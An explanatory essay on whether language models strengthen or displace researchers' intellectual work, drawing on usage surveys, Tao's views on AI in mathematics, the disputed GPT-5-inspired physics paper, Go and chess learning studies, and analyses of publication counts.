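# Does Working with AI Strengthen or Displace Human Intellectual Work in Research?

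## What does it mean to strengthen or displace research work?

Research aims to find out what nobody yet knows and to record it so that other people can check it. Most research tools have done one narrow job each, such as a telescope that gathers light or a statistics package that fits curves. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions, write, reason and code in response to instructions, so a researcher can use the same tool for the literature review, the analysis script and the grant application. Some people who study science expect this to strengthen researchers by giving them broad knowledge and more time for the hard parts. Others expect it to displace researchers, or to leave them in their jobs with weaker skills.

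The strongest language models of December 2026 read papers, write and debug code, analyse data and draft manuscripts. AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading companies that build it. It helps much less with laboratory experiments, as Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

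### The stages of research

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) divides research into six stages based on CRediT, a standard list of 14 contributor roles that journals use to record who did what on a paper. In a laboratory that studies how bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, *ideation* means deciding which mutation to look at and designing the experiment. *Data and coding* means cleaning the growth measurements and writing the software that handles them. *Execution* covers the experiments, the statistical analysis, the validation of results and the figures. *Writing* covers drafting and revising. *Funding and resources* (winning grants and supplying reagents and equipment) and *coordination* (supervising people and managing the project) run alongside these four stages. Projects constantly return to earlier stages, and a failed experiment often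 sends everyone back to ideation.

Few researchers work in only one stage. Bianchini and Coroama counted contributions to 31,161 papers that the journal PLOS ONE published in 2018 and 2019, before the current AI models existed. The average author took part in 3.2 of the six stages. About 78% of a paper's authors contributed to the writing, but only 40% contributed to data and coding. A tool that changes one stage therefore changes part of the job for many researchers and nearly all of it for a few specialists.

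### How many researchers use AI, and for what

Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025, according to the method note in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, though Bianchini and Coroama list the survey as a 2026 source. It found that 84% used AI tools, up from 57% a year earlier. The more useful figure, from Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*, is that 62% used AI specifically for research and publication tasks, up from 45%.

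Another publisher, Springer Nature, collected 10,480 responses in March 2026 for a larger survey, reported in *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Nearly half of the respondents often used AI to gather information and to edit. The share was about 48% among those with under three years' experience and about 34% among those with twenty years or more. This gap matters for training because researchers at the start of a career have had the least time to build skills without AI.

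Surveys count users, but data on what people do with the tools has to come from the companies that run them, and each company has data only on its own product. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sorts scientific requests from the month to 20 July 2026 by stage of work. Bianchini and Coroama report that reading and acquiring knowledge made up more than 35% of ChatGPT requests, writing and communication more than 30%, ideation 7% and research administration under 2%. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, software development accounted for nearly 30% of use.

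Google's numbers look quite different. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, sampled 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. By Bianchini and Coroama's account, data analysis and modelling made up 42% and research communication 14%. Scientists may well use the two products differently, but the companies also defined their categories differently, so the percentages aren't comparable across firms.

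*How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, analysed about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and compared them with estimates of how researchers spend their time. The other two counts lack such a comparison. The figures here come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Task | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Estimated share of researchers' time |
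|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideation and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Data gathering lags because so much of it is physical. Ideation is harder to explain, since the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked it first in importance for research results. Anthropic suggests that ideas come up in sessions its classifier puts in another category, that some scientists prefer to come up with ideas themselves, and that some think current models are poor at it.

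OpenAI's second study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free research plan. Reading and writing again made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Yet 68% of these scientists had used ChatGPT to develop ideas. That figure counts anyone who sent at least three such messages, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 explains in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Both findings can hold because developing an idea takes far fewer messages than writing a manuscript. The outlet also reports that scientists brought a specific question in about 35% of the ideation messages, asked for help with an existing idea in about 36%, and asked the model to propose the question in about 23%. So the scientist usually supplied the starting point.

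These studies have obvious weaknesses. The companies sell the products they studied, and software rather than people sorted the messages. The scientists in the OpenAI study had signed up for an AI plan, so they were already keen on AI. The 251 who answered its survey estimated that they worked nearly twice as fast as they would without AI, but they could only guess at their speed without it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quoted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), remarked that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The data are decent evidence of where researchers turn to AI, but weak evidence of how much they gain from it.

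### Five terms

Nobody can tell from a usage log whether the model strengthened the scientist or took over the scientist's job. A request to "analyse this dataset" might come from a statistician in a hurry or from someone who could not do the analysis. Five terms help distinguish such cases.

*Augmentation* is the use of a tool to increase what a person can do while the person still does the task. In the antibiotic laboratory, a researcher designs an experiment, asks a model which similar designs have failed, and then changes the design. *Automation* is the use of a tool to do the task in place of a person. In the same laboratory, software counts the bacterial colonies in photographs of culture plates, a task a technician used to do by eye.

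Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, sort tools along similar lines. An automatic transmission replaces the driver's expertise, while a stethoscope is useless without a doctor's. Autor, an economist, and Manyika, a Google executive, think AI can do either, but never both at once for the same task. Whether that holds depends on how the task is defined. Suppose a biologist who cannot program gets a working analysis script from a model. Bianchini and Coroama would count this as augmentation, because the tool lets the biologist do work that would otherwise need abilities they lack. The coding on its own was automated, because the biologist wrote none of it. Both descriptions are right, since the model automated the coding and augmented the biologist's project. A good deal of disagreement about AI in science comes from one side looking at the task and the other at the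 project.

*Displacement* is a fall in the human work that research needs, whether in tasks, hours or jobs. Automation often leads to displacement, but it does not always eliminate jobs. If the laboratory with the colony-counting software grows five times as many plates, the technician may have as much work as before, preparing them. If it grows the same number, the technician will have fewer hours of work.

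*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability that a person already had, because a machine now does the work. An example would be a postdoctoral researcher who wrote statistical code for years, delegated it to AI for two, and can no longer spot a wrong model specification. Autor and Manyika illustrate the danger with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. When the aircraft's airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little recent practice in flying by hand stalled an aircraft that could still fly. The accident illustrates the mechanism, but one case cannot establish how large the effect is, and this crew also had to cope with at least nineteen warning and caution messages.

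*Failure to acquire skill* means never developing an ability because a machine did the practice tasks from the start. The laboratory's new doctoral student has never written an analysis script and has no pressing reason to, because a model can do it. This can look like deskilling, since a deskilled researcher cannot write the script either. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same person at two different times, but to detect the student's missing skill they need to compare the student with others who trained without the model.

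### One researcher's week

The same tool can have several of these effects on one person in one week. The postdoctoral researcher in the antibiotic laboratory works fifty hours a week both before and after she hands coding and first drafts to a model. The hours in this example are illustrative, and no study measured them, but the net saving matches survey findings. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that scientists told Codreanu and colleagues they saved nearly seven hours a week, in a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

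| Activity | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and deciding what to test | 6 | 8 |
| Experiments at the bench | 14 | 19 |
| Writing and debugging code | 12 | 2 |
| Specifying and checking the model's code | 0 | 6 |
| Writing first drafts | 8 | 1 |
| Revising and correcting drafts | 3 | 7 |
| Meetings, supervision, grant applications | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Her coding and drafting by hand fall from twenty hours to three. She spends ten of the seventeen freed hours on specifying, checking and revising, five on experiments and two on reading. If one cares about her research on bacteria, the model has strengthened her, because she has over a third more time for experiments. It has also displaced seventeen hours of human coding and drafting, though the hours were her own, so nobody lost a job.

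The same requests to the same model could also put someone out of work. A part-time programmer might have written the laboratory's code until the postdoctoral researcher began getting it from the model, and the laboratory might then let the programmer's contract lapse. Bianchini and Coroama expect such cases because a model gives one person some of what a collaborator used to supply. More researchers can then do a given task alone, and a team needs fewer people to do it.

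The effect on her own coding is less clear. Six hours a week of reading and testing code might keep the skill alive, or might turn into skimming, and the table doesn't show which. The doctoral student who joins in the "after" period has no coding skill to preserve.

Real accounts of this kind are rare, but Bianchini and Coroama published one for their own paper, rating AI involvement in each of the 14 CRediT roles from zero to five. AI was most involved in software, data curation and visualization. Its involvement was limited in conceptualization and methodology, where both authors also worked, and there was none in supervision, project administration or funding. Some scientists expect AI to take on more of the work. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, foresees researchers starting the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight.

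### Four measures

Claims that AI is good or bad for researchers usually rest on one of four things, and evidence for one rarely applies to the others.

*Output* is the amount and quality of finished work, such as papers, datasets or proofs. *Skill* is what a person can do without AI. *Employment* is the number of people or paid hours that research uses. *Understanding* is how well people can explain why a result holds and predict what would happen under different conditions.

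Suppose, again for illustration, that a laboratory of ten people produces ten papers a year and that AI doubles each person's output. If the laboratory has enough money, samples and questions for twenty papers, it keeps all ten people. If its funders want only ten papers, it needs only five people. The increase in output per person therefore does not by itself determine the effect on employment. Output can also increase without any gain in understanding. A model might write software that correctly identifies resistant strains, and the laboratory could publish the result without anyone there knowing which features the software relies on. Conversely, a student who spends a month rederiving a known result adds nothing to output but may learn a great deal. Skill and employment can also change separately. A programmer who loses a contract keeps the skill, at least for a while, and a researcher's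 skills can decline while they are still employed.

*Assisted performance*, meaning how well somebody does with AI available, doesn't by itself show how skilled they are. Imagine two doctoral students who each score 85 out of 100 on a data analysis with a language model's help. Without it, one scores 80 and the other 30. The assisted score measures the student and the model together, so it can rise because the model improved even while the student got worse. Only a test of *unassisted performance*, meaning how well each does without AI, would tell the two students apart. Bianchini and Coroama's economic model also describes what a researcher can do with the tool available. They assume that access to a language model never reduces a researcher's capabilities, which is reasonable for the short run they consider, but concede in a footnote that sustained reliance might erode skills over a longer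 period.

Autor and Manyika think people need to keep their expertise in practice where they are the last safeguard against a machine's errors, but not where the machine works flawlessly or its failures do no harm while somebody fixes them. Researchers are often the last safeguard. Scientists in the study by Liao and colleagues asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. About 45% of those surveyed complained, in 许's account, that checking and correcting answers took time and limited the value of the tool. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want people to stay in charge of peer review, ethical evaluation and the validation of results, at least for now. A neuroscience laboratory could probably let its members forget how to format a bibliography,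 but whether it could let them forget how to tell a sound analysis from a bad one depends on whether someone or something else would catch the bad ones.

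## Which human capacities can a language model extend?

People who expect language models to strengthen researchers usually start from a limit of the human mind that the models don't share. Nobody can read more than a small part of the literature, keep twenty variables in mind at once, or try out two hundred ideas in a month. A researcher might gain these abilities by using a model that has them. But the researcher still has to judge the model's output and sometimes absorb it, which is much harder for some capacities than for others.

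### Breadth and the burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that researchers must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Every generation starts out knowing nothing and learns at a limited rate. New researchers must therefore either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for discovery, or learn a narrower slice, which makes them depend on teams because nobody can carry an idea through alone. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin did, and perhaps nobody else in the world did at the time.

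Jones looked for evidence of the burden of knowledge in 2.9 million American patents granted between 1963 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, with increases in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones took as a sign of specialization. The age figures are the least reliable, because he got birth dates from a public website that matched only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors weren't a random sample.

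Jones found, to his surprise, that inventors started at about the same age in every field, even though fields with more accumulated knowledge had bigger teams and narrower specialists. He explains this with a model in which people choose both a field and how much to learn. They move toward the fields that pay best for the effort until expected incomes even out, and after that nobody will accept longer training for the same income. People in deeper fields therefore specialize more instead of training longer. If he is right, a tool that supplied knowledge from outside a researcher's specialty would help most in those fields.

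Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One possible cause is the burden of knowledge. Another is that the easy ideas have already been found, a problem that wider reading would do less to solve.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that hardly anyone is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, while an AI system can draw on both fields at once. Kohli has a product to promote, but the mathematician Yang-Hui He gives a concrete example in Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?* A colleague had a question so technical that even experts didn't know the answer right away. It concerned the monster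 group, an enormous algebraic object. A language model led them to a theorem buried in an old treatise, which Yang-Hui He thinks they would never have found with ordinary search tools.

The hard part there was finding the theorem, since a mathematician can read a theorem once it turns up. In other cases the hard part is learning a field well enough to tell good work from bad. Suppose Hoff had asked a model for the chip design instead of asking Faggin. He could not have found faults by reading the design, but he could have had the chip made and tested it. A model can stand in for a missing teammate when somebody without the teammate's expertise can test the result. Otherwise the user still has to learn much of the field. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude for a research project in his own area, reports in *Vibe physics* that he found domain expertise essential for judging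 Claude's accuracy.

AI may also increase the amount researchers have to learn. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, and that mathematicians around the world have been trying to digest them since. If models help people publish faster as well as read faster, keeping up may not get any easier. Easier access to other fields also doesn't guarantee that researchers will work on more varied topics, since AI could draw them toward the same ones.

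### Breadth for machines, depth for people?

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, that AI excels at breadth and human experts excel at depth. He wanted mathematicians to reorganize so that AI would survey whole families of problems and make the easy observations, and human experts would then work on whatever turned out to be hard.

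Tao's evidence came largely from the Erdős problems, some 1,100 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, almost all of which had next to no literature. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. When people ran models systematically across the collection, the success rate on any one problem was perhaps 1% or 2%. Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres high in a dark mountain range. They can reach the top of every low wall, but they can't grab a handhold halfway up a cliff and continue from there.

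He noticed the same pattern in his own work. The kind of paper he now writes, with more code, more plots and a deeper literature search, would take him five times as long without AI. But he still uses pen and paper for the hardest part, and AI would not have saved much time on the kind of paper he wrote in 2020. His papers have become richer and broader, but not necessarily deeper.

Tao's claim about breadth has held up well, but his claim about depth quickly became outdated because he was describing the models of early 2026. He told Patel that fully autonomous, one-shot attempts were the wrong approach to a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and that he could imagine clever people with very powerful AI tools solving such a problem. In November 2026 the hypothesis was proved with AI, and *The Work of Mathematical Production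 in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a post of 21 November on its verification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields Medalist, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), he reported by August 2026 that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

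In his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao turned from what AI can do to what mathematics is for, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* summarizes his warning that chasing achievements that are easy to benchmark may cause the goals of mathematics to diverge, and that proofs may arrive faster than people can verify, explain and absorb them. In his essay from the lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he discloses using AI to search the literature, make diagrams, complete text and convert his slides into a paper, the same secondary tasks he had described in March.

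So human experts can't count on staying ahead of AI in depth, at least in mathematics. This weakens Tao's division of labour more than it weakens the case that AI can extend human capacities, because a mathematician with a broad assistant gains reach whether or not the assistant is also deep. The assistant's depth does affect how much the mathematician still adds, and only trials of people working with AI can measure that.

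### Thinking in more dimensions

Some enthusiasts make the bolder claim that language models let people think in higher dimensions. "Thinking in higher dimensions" covers three separate claims, about how models represent concepts, how many variables models can weigh, and how many angles a user can take on an idea.

Language models represent text in a space of many dimensions, but this shows very little about whether they extend human thinking. GPT-3, a model from 2020, turned each piece of text into a list of 12,288 numbers, or a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. Points that lie close together tend to have related meanings, which is part of why the models work. But a twelve-megapixel photograph is also a point in a space of millions of dimensions, and people don't generally think that looking at one extends the mind. Human brains presumably encode concepts across a great many neurons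 too, and the user never sees the model's coordinates.

Human working memory can hold only a few interacting variables at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Accuracy and speed fell between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. Machine learning doesn't have this limit. In 2017 Yang-Hui He trained a very simple, specialized neural network on data about Calabi-Yau manifolds, the high-dimensional shapes used in string theory. It predicted some of their topological features with high accuracy, although it had no built-in knowledge of geometry. A language model that answers from the conversation alone may handle twenty variables badly, but it can write and run a program that handles them well. Whether the prediction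 comes from a specialized network or such a program, the user can get a result that no unaided person could have produced. The user doesn't necessarily get the reasoning behind it.

*Rotating the Space*, an essay by sbgeoaiphd, claims that a language model can help people examine an idea from several angles. It treats any text as a shadow of an idea. One shadow misleads, but a viewer can work out an object's shape from several shadows cast from different directions. A model can quickly recast a half-formed thought as a counter-argument, a metaphor or an explanation for a hostile expert, and the user learns something from each version. The essay is presented as evidence for this, since Claude wrote its sentences after several hours of conversation with a man named Sam. But a single essay can't show that Sam ended up thinking better than he would have with a notebook or a sceptical friend.

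An invented example shows where the shadow picture is accurate. Suppose each of eight bacterial strains may carry any combination of three mutations, A, B and C. The digits below stand for A, B and C in that order, and 1 means the mutation is present.

| Group | All three mutations | With C hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to the antibiotic | 000, 110, 101, 011 | 00, 11, 10, 01 |
| Resistant to the antibiotic | 100, 010, 001, 111 | 10, 01, 00, 11 |

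In three dimensions the groups have no strain in common. With C hidden, both groups contain the same four combinations of A and B, so a researcher who measured only A and B could not tell them apart. The same happens if A or B is hidden instead, and looking at all three of these two-dimensional views in turn doesn't help. A view that counts the mutations does separate the groups, because the sensitive strains have zero or two and the resistant strains have one or three.

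More angles therefore help only if one of them is right and somebody picks it out. *Thinking About Thinking With Machines That Think* argues that, without deliberate steering, a model drifts toward the middle of its training data. The idea was tested in a doctoral course where seven neuroscience students wrote down their intentions before starting an essay. The course then compared each result with the model's best output from the same starting point. The students narrowed down the possibilities in different ways that reflected their own judgement. Seven students are too few to settle much, but the finding is consistent with the bacteria example, where asking for more of the usual views would never have helped.

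In the example, nothing is lost when the model's answer reaches a person as ordinary text. The sentence "Resistant strains carry an odd number of these mutations" contains the whole three-dimensional pattern, and it would work just as well for three hundred mutations. Unlike a flat shadow, a sentence can state a rule about any number of dimensions, so long as the rule is short.

Suppose that resistance depends on three hundred mutations, each with a small effect and many of them changing the effects of others. A model could correctly predict that a strain is resistant and identify the three mutations that matter most, but the researcher could not use that information to predict the next strain by hand. Code conveys more than prose because the researcher can run it on new strains, but they don't learn the pattern by running it.

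Language models seem best suited to extending our ability to find patterns that are hard to discover but easy to state. Johannes Kepler spent about twenty years trying out relations between the planets before he found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. A student can now learn this rule in a minute. If a model could do the search, a person would still get the whole benefit of the rule.

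### Cheap trials of ideas

Tao told Patel that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless. He also uses AI to test ideas. In Nicholson's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026), published by OpenAI, Tao says that easier exploration lets him try "crazier things", because he can ask a model to do a long routine calculation instead of spending hours finding out that an idea fails at the first step.

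How much time a model saves depends on how long its results take to check. If a fraction *p* of its suggestions is right and each takes time *t* to check, each good result requires an average of *t*/*p* of checking. At Tao's success rate of 1% to 2%, a mathematician who needs a day to check each attempt would spend 50 to 100 days per success. If the model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can check them, so the low success rate hardly matters. Most sciences have no such automatic check. Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable, but Kohli acknowledges that laboratories must still make and test the promising ones.

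The clearest case of what can go wrong comes from theoretical physics. In *How useful is AI for research?* (2026), Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University describes testing GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, by asking it to explain a paper on quantum mechanics that he had written in 2014, which it did essentially perfectly. When he pushed it to extend the work to relativistic theories, it suggested an approach and a set of equations. These became the core of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), published in *Physics Letters B*. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu announced it as probably the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI.

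The paper is about a possible change to quantum mechanics that would make it nonlinear, meaning that the law for how a system changes over time would depend on the system's state. The standard theory is linear, so its law does not depend on the state. Hsu wanted to know whether nonlinear theories can obey relativity, in which there is no universal "now". A theory that obeys relativity must give the same predictions however spacetime is divided into successive moments.

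GPT-5 proposed using a formulation developed by the physicists Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, which describes how a quantum state changes from one slice of spacetime to the next. Pushing a slice forward a little at a point *x* and then at a distant point *y* must give the same result as doing it in the reverse order. In a linear theory, this requires that *H*(*x*)*H*(*y*) = *H*(*y*)*H*(*x*), where *H*(*x*) is the energy operator at *x*. Hsu derived the extra terms that appear when *H* depends on the state and concluded that nonlinear evolution in general violates the resulting condition.

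Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied within weeks. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he applied GPT-5's test to three kinds of theory, each in a linear and a nonlinear version. Both versions of the local theory, in which the energy at a point depends only on that point, passed, while both versions of the two nonlocal theories failed. The test was detecting nonlocality, whether or not the theory was linear.

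Physicists had also known the real obstacle for 35 years. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that if two people share entangled particles in a nonlinear theory, one person's measurement instantly changes the law governing the other's particle, so they could signal faster than light. GPT-5's test leaves out entanglement, so it can't detect this problem. Hsu's paper cites Gisin and Polchinski, and argues that nonlinear evolution would eventually break the test's assumptions even in local theories. Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, rejected that step in his *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), showing that the condition still holds when the nonlinearity is local.

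Oppenheim holds that local nonlinear theories break relativity in a way the test misses, while Diósi thinks they respect it and lose only causality. But both critics reject the paper's central conclusion, and their argument looks stronger than Hsu's. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) notes that physicists have rebutted an argument of this kind, and it agrees with the critics that the condition tests for locality.

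Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, was more generous about GPT-5's contribution. He wrote in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the central idea would have impressed him coming from a graduate student, and that the test might still rule out a newer nonlinear theory whose nonlocality is well hidden. He also pointed out that Hsu had given the model a sizeable hint, and that the model had missed a 1994 paper, with over a hundred citations, that undermines the Tomonaga-Schwinger approach. Hsu answered that the 1994 result concerns evolution between distant slices, not the tiny steps his condition uses.

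In the comments on Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Sabine Hossenfelder argued that much human work on the foundations of quantum mechanics is just as confused. She may be right, but producing average papers more easily doesn't make a researcher more capable. Another commenter noticed that the journal article credits AI with checking, formatting and exploring related work, but doesn't mention its role in the main idea, so someone who read only the article would not learn where that idea came from.

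The work that GPT-5 failed to use properly was in the published literature, where a model trained on so much text ought to be strongest. Hsu's safeguard also failed. He has one model generate a step and others, often from different companies, check it, because he expects different systems to fail in different ways. When Oppenheim gave the published paper to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none of them found the error until he pointed to it. The journal's referees had missed it as well. Today's models might do better, but using several checkers doesn't make them independent if they share a blind spot.

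A later case, involving gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, went better. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem and that a second OpenAI system proved it after running for twelve hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand. The answer was a definite mathematical formula, so they could establish that it was correct. Hsu's calculation, by contrast, could be mostly right and still answer the wrong question, and it took somebody who knew the subject to see that. Still, the mistaken paper was useful to Diósi, whose disagreement with it led him to a more general proof about nonlinear theories, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), in which he thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions.

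### Do people keep what machines find?

So far, this section has covered what researchers can do while using a model. A stronger kind of extension would leave a person more capable even without it. The best evidence for this comes from board games, where machines surpassed people years ago.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals soon began to train with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from a 71-year period. They used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also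 made more moves that nobody had played before, and the new moves were more often good ones.

Professionals may not consult a program during a game, so the study measures unassisted play. It has no control group, however, because every professional went through the same change. The effect of that change therefore can't be separated from anything else that improved play after 2016. The researchers also scored the moves with the kind of program that players now study, so some of the improvement may come from players memorizing openings that the program rates highly. The study doesn't show how well players understand why the new moves work.

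In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in the network's internal numbers, representing each one as a direction in a high-dimensional space. They kept only concepts that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. For each concept, they chose a set of chess positions to give to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters first solved positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

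The AlphaZero study is the most direct evidence that people can learn something from a machine's high-dimensional representation, and they learned it through examples rather than an explanation in words. The evidence is very limited, though. Only four people took part, and there was no comparison group, so some of their improvement could be due to practice. The study also did not test whether they remembered the concepts months later. Because the researchers discarded concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn, the result can't be used to estimate how much of what AlphaZero knows can't be taught.

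Scientists will find this harder than Go players do. A Go professional can have a program score any move in seconds, thousands of times a year, and each game ends with a winner. Research seldom gives such quick or reliable feedback. As Tao pointed out to Patel, Copernicus's Sun-centred model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one until Kepler improved it decades later. An astronomer who had trained by judging theories on predictive accuracy would therefore have learned to prefer the wrong one.

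## Do researchers who use AI produce more, and is the work as good?

The published record, which is large and public, is the nearest thing researchers have to the scores in Go. To use it, a study has to identify researchers who used AI, find comparable researchers who didn't, and count what both groups published. Few authors disclose their tools in a form that a computer can search, so most studies infer AI use from the text of the papers. Researchers also choose whether to use AI, so users and non-users differ before any tool has an effect. Paper counts also don't measure quality, because a major discovery and a reworking of earlier results can each count as one paper.

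### Three times as many papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

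To find the papers that used AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences to identify AI use from a title and abstract. Twelve experts then labelled 1,320 papers, and BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels on the F1 measure, which combines the share of marked papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers the model finds. BERT marked 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

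Most of this AI is not ChatGPT. Common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades old, and the neural networks that became standard for image recognition in the 2010s. Language models are also among the most frequent methods, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the years since 2023 preliminary. A materials scientist who trained a neural network in 2017 counts as an AI user, but a chemist who drafted a whole paper with ChatGPT in 2024 without mentioning it probably doesn't.

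Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also followed 2.3 million careers to see when junior scientists first appeared as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the project. The expected wait was 7.33 years for AI users and 8.70 years for the rest. AI users were also more likely to reach that position at all, but this result is less certain because it passed only a lax statistical test, and in only four of the six disciplines.

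Hao and colleagues' comparison does not establish that AI triples a scientist's output, because it sorts people by whether they had published a paper that BERT marked as using AI, and people who publish more have more chances to publish one. Suppose nine scientists in ten publish one paper a year, the tenth publishes eleven, and a useless detector marks one paper in a thousand at random. The prolific scientist is about eleven times as likely as any of the others to have a marked paper. The average scientist publishes two papers a year, but the average scientist with a marked paper publishes about 6.5. Random marks would therefore make it look as if AI users publish more than three times as much as everyone else.

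BERT is much better than a random detector, but its mistakes matter more than its score suggests because AI papers are so rare. If it wrongly marked only one ordinary paper in 400, about 100,000 of the 310,957 papers it identified as AI papers would be false positives, and a check on 1,320 papers can't rule out an error rate that low. Such mistakes mostly blur the difference between AI papers and other papers, but they exaggerate the difference between researchers who use AI and those who don't, because prolific researchers have more papers that could be wrongly marked.

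Hao and colleagues tested for selection by comparing scientists who started their careers in similar positions, and the AI users still did better. This accounts for differences that were visible early on, but not for later ones, as when a scientist got a big grant in year six, hired a larger group, published more, and happened to take up machine learning along the way. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't fully establish cause.

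### Before and after the chatbot

One way around the problem is to follow the same researchers over time. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) does this with 2.1 million preprints, or papers posted online before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (strongest in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

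Kusumegi and colleagues used vocabulary to estimate who was writing with AI. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, and then estimated what fraction of each later abstract looked machine-written. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first month in which one of the author's abstracts crossed a threshold. They compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who never crossed it. They excluded preprints in the core areas of AI, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

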